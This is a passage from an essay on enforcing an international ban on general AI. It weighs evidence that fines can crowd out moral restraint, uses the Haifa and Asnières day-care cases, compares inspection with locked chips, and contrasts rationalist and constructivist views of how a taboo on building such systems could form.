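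Both explanations matter for a ban on general AI. If a price replaces guilt, a company that can pay for a breach may stop seeing it as wrong. If a price removes fear of the unknown, a government can learn from a treaty's list of modest sanctions exactly how little it has to fear. A treaty might work better if it defined precisely what it forbids but left some doubt about how severely its members would respond.

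Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives weaken moral motives more often than they strengthen them. An incentive can reveal that whoever imposed it is selfish or distrustful, suggest that the situation is a market, offend people's wish to decide for themselves, or change the values they learn. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also relay Thomas Schelling's account that White House staff in the early 1950s came to Saturday meetings willingly until the president ordered overtime pay, after which the meetings virtually disappeared. The cost model assumes that a penalty adds to existing restraint. If a penalty of 2 instead removed a moral cost of 4, total restraint would fall from 4 to 2.

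Penalties do not always have this effect. People asked in surveys to imagine the day-care situation mostly say that a fine would make them more punctual. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine also got the opposite result from Haifa's. After it introduced a penalty at its 32 children's centres in January 2013, late pick-ups fell from an average of 159 a month to 96, according to Deschamps and Pénin (2014) in *La construction d'une sanction*. The town had consulted parents first and justified the penalty by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Every centre had the penalty, so the study had no comparison group and cannot show which of these features mattered.

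Deschamps and Pénin also explain how enforcement can protect a norm. Parents pick up their children on time partly because they believe that others do, and if they see others arriving late without consequence, they may stop bothering. Inspection does the same for two governments that would both prefer to pause, by reassuring each that the other is pausing too. Because inspection doesn't set a fine for breaches, it need not turn the norm into a transaction. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes likewise find that penalties can strengthen cooperation when members of a group impose them on one another, which is closer to mutual inspection than to a fine imposed by an authority. All this evidence is about individuals, and applying it to states is a guess.

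Enforcement may be riskier inside laboratories. In *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (2026), Schmelz and Bowles surveyed 3,306 Germans and found that enforced limits on how people live would provoke strong resistance, even among those who would make the same changes voluntarily. The draft treaty's limits on research would depend partly on whistleblowers, and engineers are more likely to report a colleague for doing something they think is wrong than for something that is only unlicensed. A regime that treated all researchers as suspects could therefore make them less willing to report violations. Asnières suggests involving researchers in writing the rules and explaining the danger before threatening anyone.

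Instead of relying on conscience, governments could require chips that refuse forbidden computations. Aarne and Petrie think inspection would probably be more stable. If one government unlocked its chips, its rival's would still be locked, whereas a government that detects a breach through inspection can respond immediately. Inspection also leaves people able to break the rule, so they can get used to keeping it.

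### What a rationalist and a constructivist would conclude

A rationalist would accept that a taboo could turn a forced race into a game of trust, provided the governments were already close to that point and could inspect each other. But on this view m, the cost of breaking the taboo, is one cost among others, and the gains from building will eventually exceed it unless fear grows too. The sensible policy is then to use the time the taboo provides to make AI safe or to make cheating easier to detect. Bourgon, who wants the ban, reaches nearly the same conclusion when he says the world would have to decide what to do with its 10 or 20 years.

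A constructivist would object that this treats the prize as fixed by technology. Governments want to win partly for the standing it brings, and a victory the rest of the world considered monstrous would bring less of it. A government that had internalized the taboo would not weigh m against the prize at all. But the objections to general AI so far are mostly about danger, and a taboo based only on danger could end once engineers showed a system was safe.

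The constructivist argument also depends on the taboo having time to form. The nuclear taboo took about 15 years to become strong enough to defeat Dulles's campaign against it, and women's suffrage took 82 years to reach its tipping point. If Bourgon is right about how long a halt could last, a taboo on building general AI would have to form as fast as the nuclear one did, without an event like Hiroshima, before building became cheap enough to do in secret.
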